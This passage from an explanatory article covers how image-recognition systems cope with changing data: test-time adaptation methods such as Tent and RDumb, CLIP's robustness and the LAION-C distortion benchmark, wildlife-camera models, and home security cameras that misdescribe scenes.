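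The software did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, perhaps because fashions changed back, so accuracy didn't simply decline with age. Retraining on a fixed schedule could therefore come too late in one decade and be unnecessary in another.

None of the 13 training methods Yao and colleagues compared was consistently better than ordinary training. The best method on the yearbook photographs averaged the network's internal values during training and reached 84.3%. This was nearly five points higher than ordinary training, but repeated runs of ordinary training varied by about six points. The same method made no difference on the satellite pictures.

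### Adapting during use

Software can also adjust itself to new images as they arrive, without labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021), in *Tent*, had a network reduce the uncertainty of its own answers. For confidence scores $c_k$, the measure of uncertainty is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k c_k \log c_k$$

After each batch of images, Tent slightly changes how the network rescales its internal values to lower the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is lower when the network's scores favor one answer more strongly. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. On artificially distorted ImageNet pictures, Tent reduced the error rate from about 60% to 44%.

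The method works when the network's initial predictions are mostly right, because it increases the network's confidence in them whether they are right or wrong. The power company's software would read 123.4 as 1234 with even higher confidence, and nothing in the images would correct the error.

Errors can also build up over long use. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on a long stream of gradually changing distortions. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. Resetting an adapting network to its original state at regular intervals worked as well as or better than the best of them. Users of adaptation therefore still need a labelled sample to know whether it is helping.

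### CLIP and the breadth of its training data

Large pretrained models offer another way to avoid local labels. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. One network turns a picture into a row of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the rows for matching pairs closer together. To recognise a bobcat, the software compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a bobcat" and chooses the closest phrase.

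CLIP lost far less accuracy on new test sets than earlier networks did. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a standard network trained on those labels. On ImageNetV2, which repeated ImageNet's collection process, CLIP scored 70.1% and the standard network 64.3%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%.

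This is partly because CLIP could not learn patterns specific to ImageNet. When OpenAI's researchers trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine percentage points, but its average accuracy on the changed test sets fell slightly.

The breadth of the training data seems to matter more. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the use of captions and the amount of data. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and the others contributed little or nothing.

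But a test is no longer new if similar pictures were in the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web images used to train models like CLIP, and easily found the blur, noise and bad weather that older tests add artificially. An earlier experiment by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues suggests that such overlap can't fully explain CLIP's performance. They removed the training images most similar to several well-known tests and retrained CLIP. It did worse on some of the tests, but its overall performance stayed high.

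### Distortions the web doesn't contain

Li and colleagues then made six distortions unlikely to occur on the web. For example, they rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures or covered them with hundreds of small stickers. Software and 19 people sorted the distorted images into 16 classes, so guessing would score about 6%.

| Who or what answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet alone | 19.9% |
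| Average person | 47.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| Large CLIP model with further training | 57.3% |
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% |

The broad models did far better than the older network, and the best of them beat the best person. This is strong evidence that they gained more than familiarity with blur and noise. However, people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and they still did better than the models on the mosaics. Li and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes used visible parts of the background when stickers hid the object. This could fail if the object appeared somewhere unusual.

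Training on the distortions themselves raised the large CLIP model's average accuracy on distorted pictures from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. When an operator knows exactly what has changed and can produce plenty of examples, retraining can recover most of the loss.

GPT-4o and Gemini can still make mistakes about ordinary objects. Lin and colleagues found that on the ordinary yes-or-no questions in OODBench, GPT-4o was right 92.0% of the time and Gemini 91.1%. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 65.1% of the time and Gemini 63.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest questions to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary ones to 78.1%.

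Scores from CLIP and another model determined which questions counted as hardest, so these figures don't apply to everyday pictures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Jeon and colleagues ran BioCLIP 2, a more recent wildlife model, without local training at 546 cameras. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them, where an operator could reasonably start without training labels. At another 162, its accuracy was between 50% and 80%. Its confidence scores were only moderately related to its accuracy, so an operator would need some labelled pictures to find out how accurate the model was at their site.

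More training data doesn't guarantee better results at a given place either. SpeciesNet, a global model trained on more than 65 million images, got 73.4% of the British photographs right even when Fergus accepted broader answers. It often gave only a vague label such as "mammal". The September 2026 version of DeepFaune, built for European animals, got 91.4% right. SpeciesNet was the best of the models at recognising empty pictures, though, so a reserve that mainly wants to discard those might prefer it.

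### Home cameras that describe what they see

Home security cameras at millions of doors now use broad models, which describe the scene in a sentence instead of reporting "motion detected". *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes a Houston woman who was at work when her Wyze camera mistook the brake lights of her neighbour's car for flames and alerted her that the neighbour's house was on fire.

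Other cameras mistook a raccoon and an owner sweeping in brown clothes for bears, and a teenager's reflection in a glass door for a person outside. The Houston owner still loves her camera, which can identify a blue jay and describe a man's shirt and the make of the truck beside him. A narrow detector with only the labels "person", "vehicle" and "animal" would not have called the raccoon a bear, but it also couldn't have identified the blue jay.

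These are anecdotes, and none of the companies gave an error rate. Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate, and customers told Ring that they like knowing when a parcel has arrived or a relative is home. Even a very low error rate would produce many strange alerts. If a camera records 50 clips a day and the software wrongly reports a fire in one clip in 100,000, a household would get a false fire alert about once every five and a half years. A million such cameras would produce 500 a day. Some households also get more errors than others, since the same car may brake outside the same window every evening. The Houston owner has received the fire warning more than once.

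Wyze and Ring both say that customers' responses help improve their software. Those responses probably have the same bias as the power company's review queue. A customer who gets an alert about a bear in the garden will look at the video and may report the mistake, but someone whose camera describes a burglar as a visitor may never open the clip. To find unreported errors, the companies would need people to check a random sample of clips, with the owners' permission.
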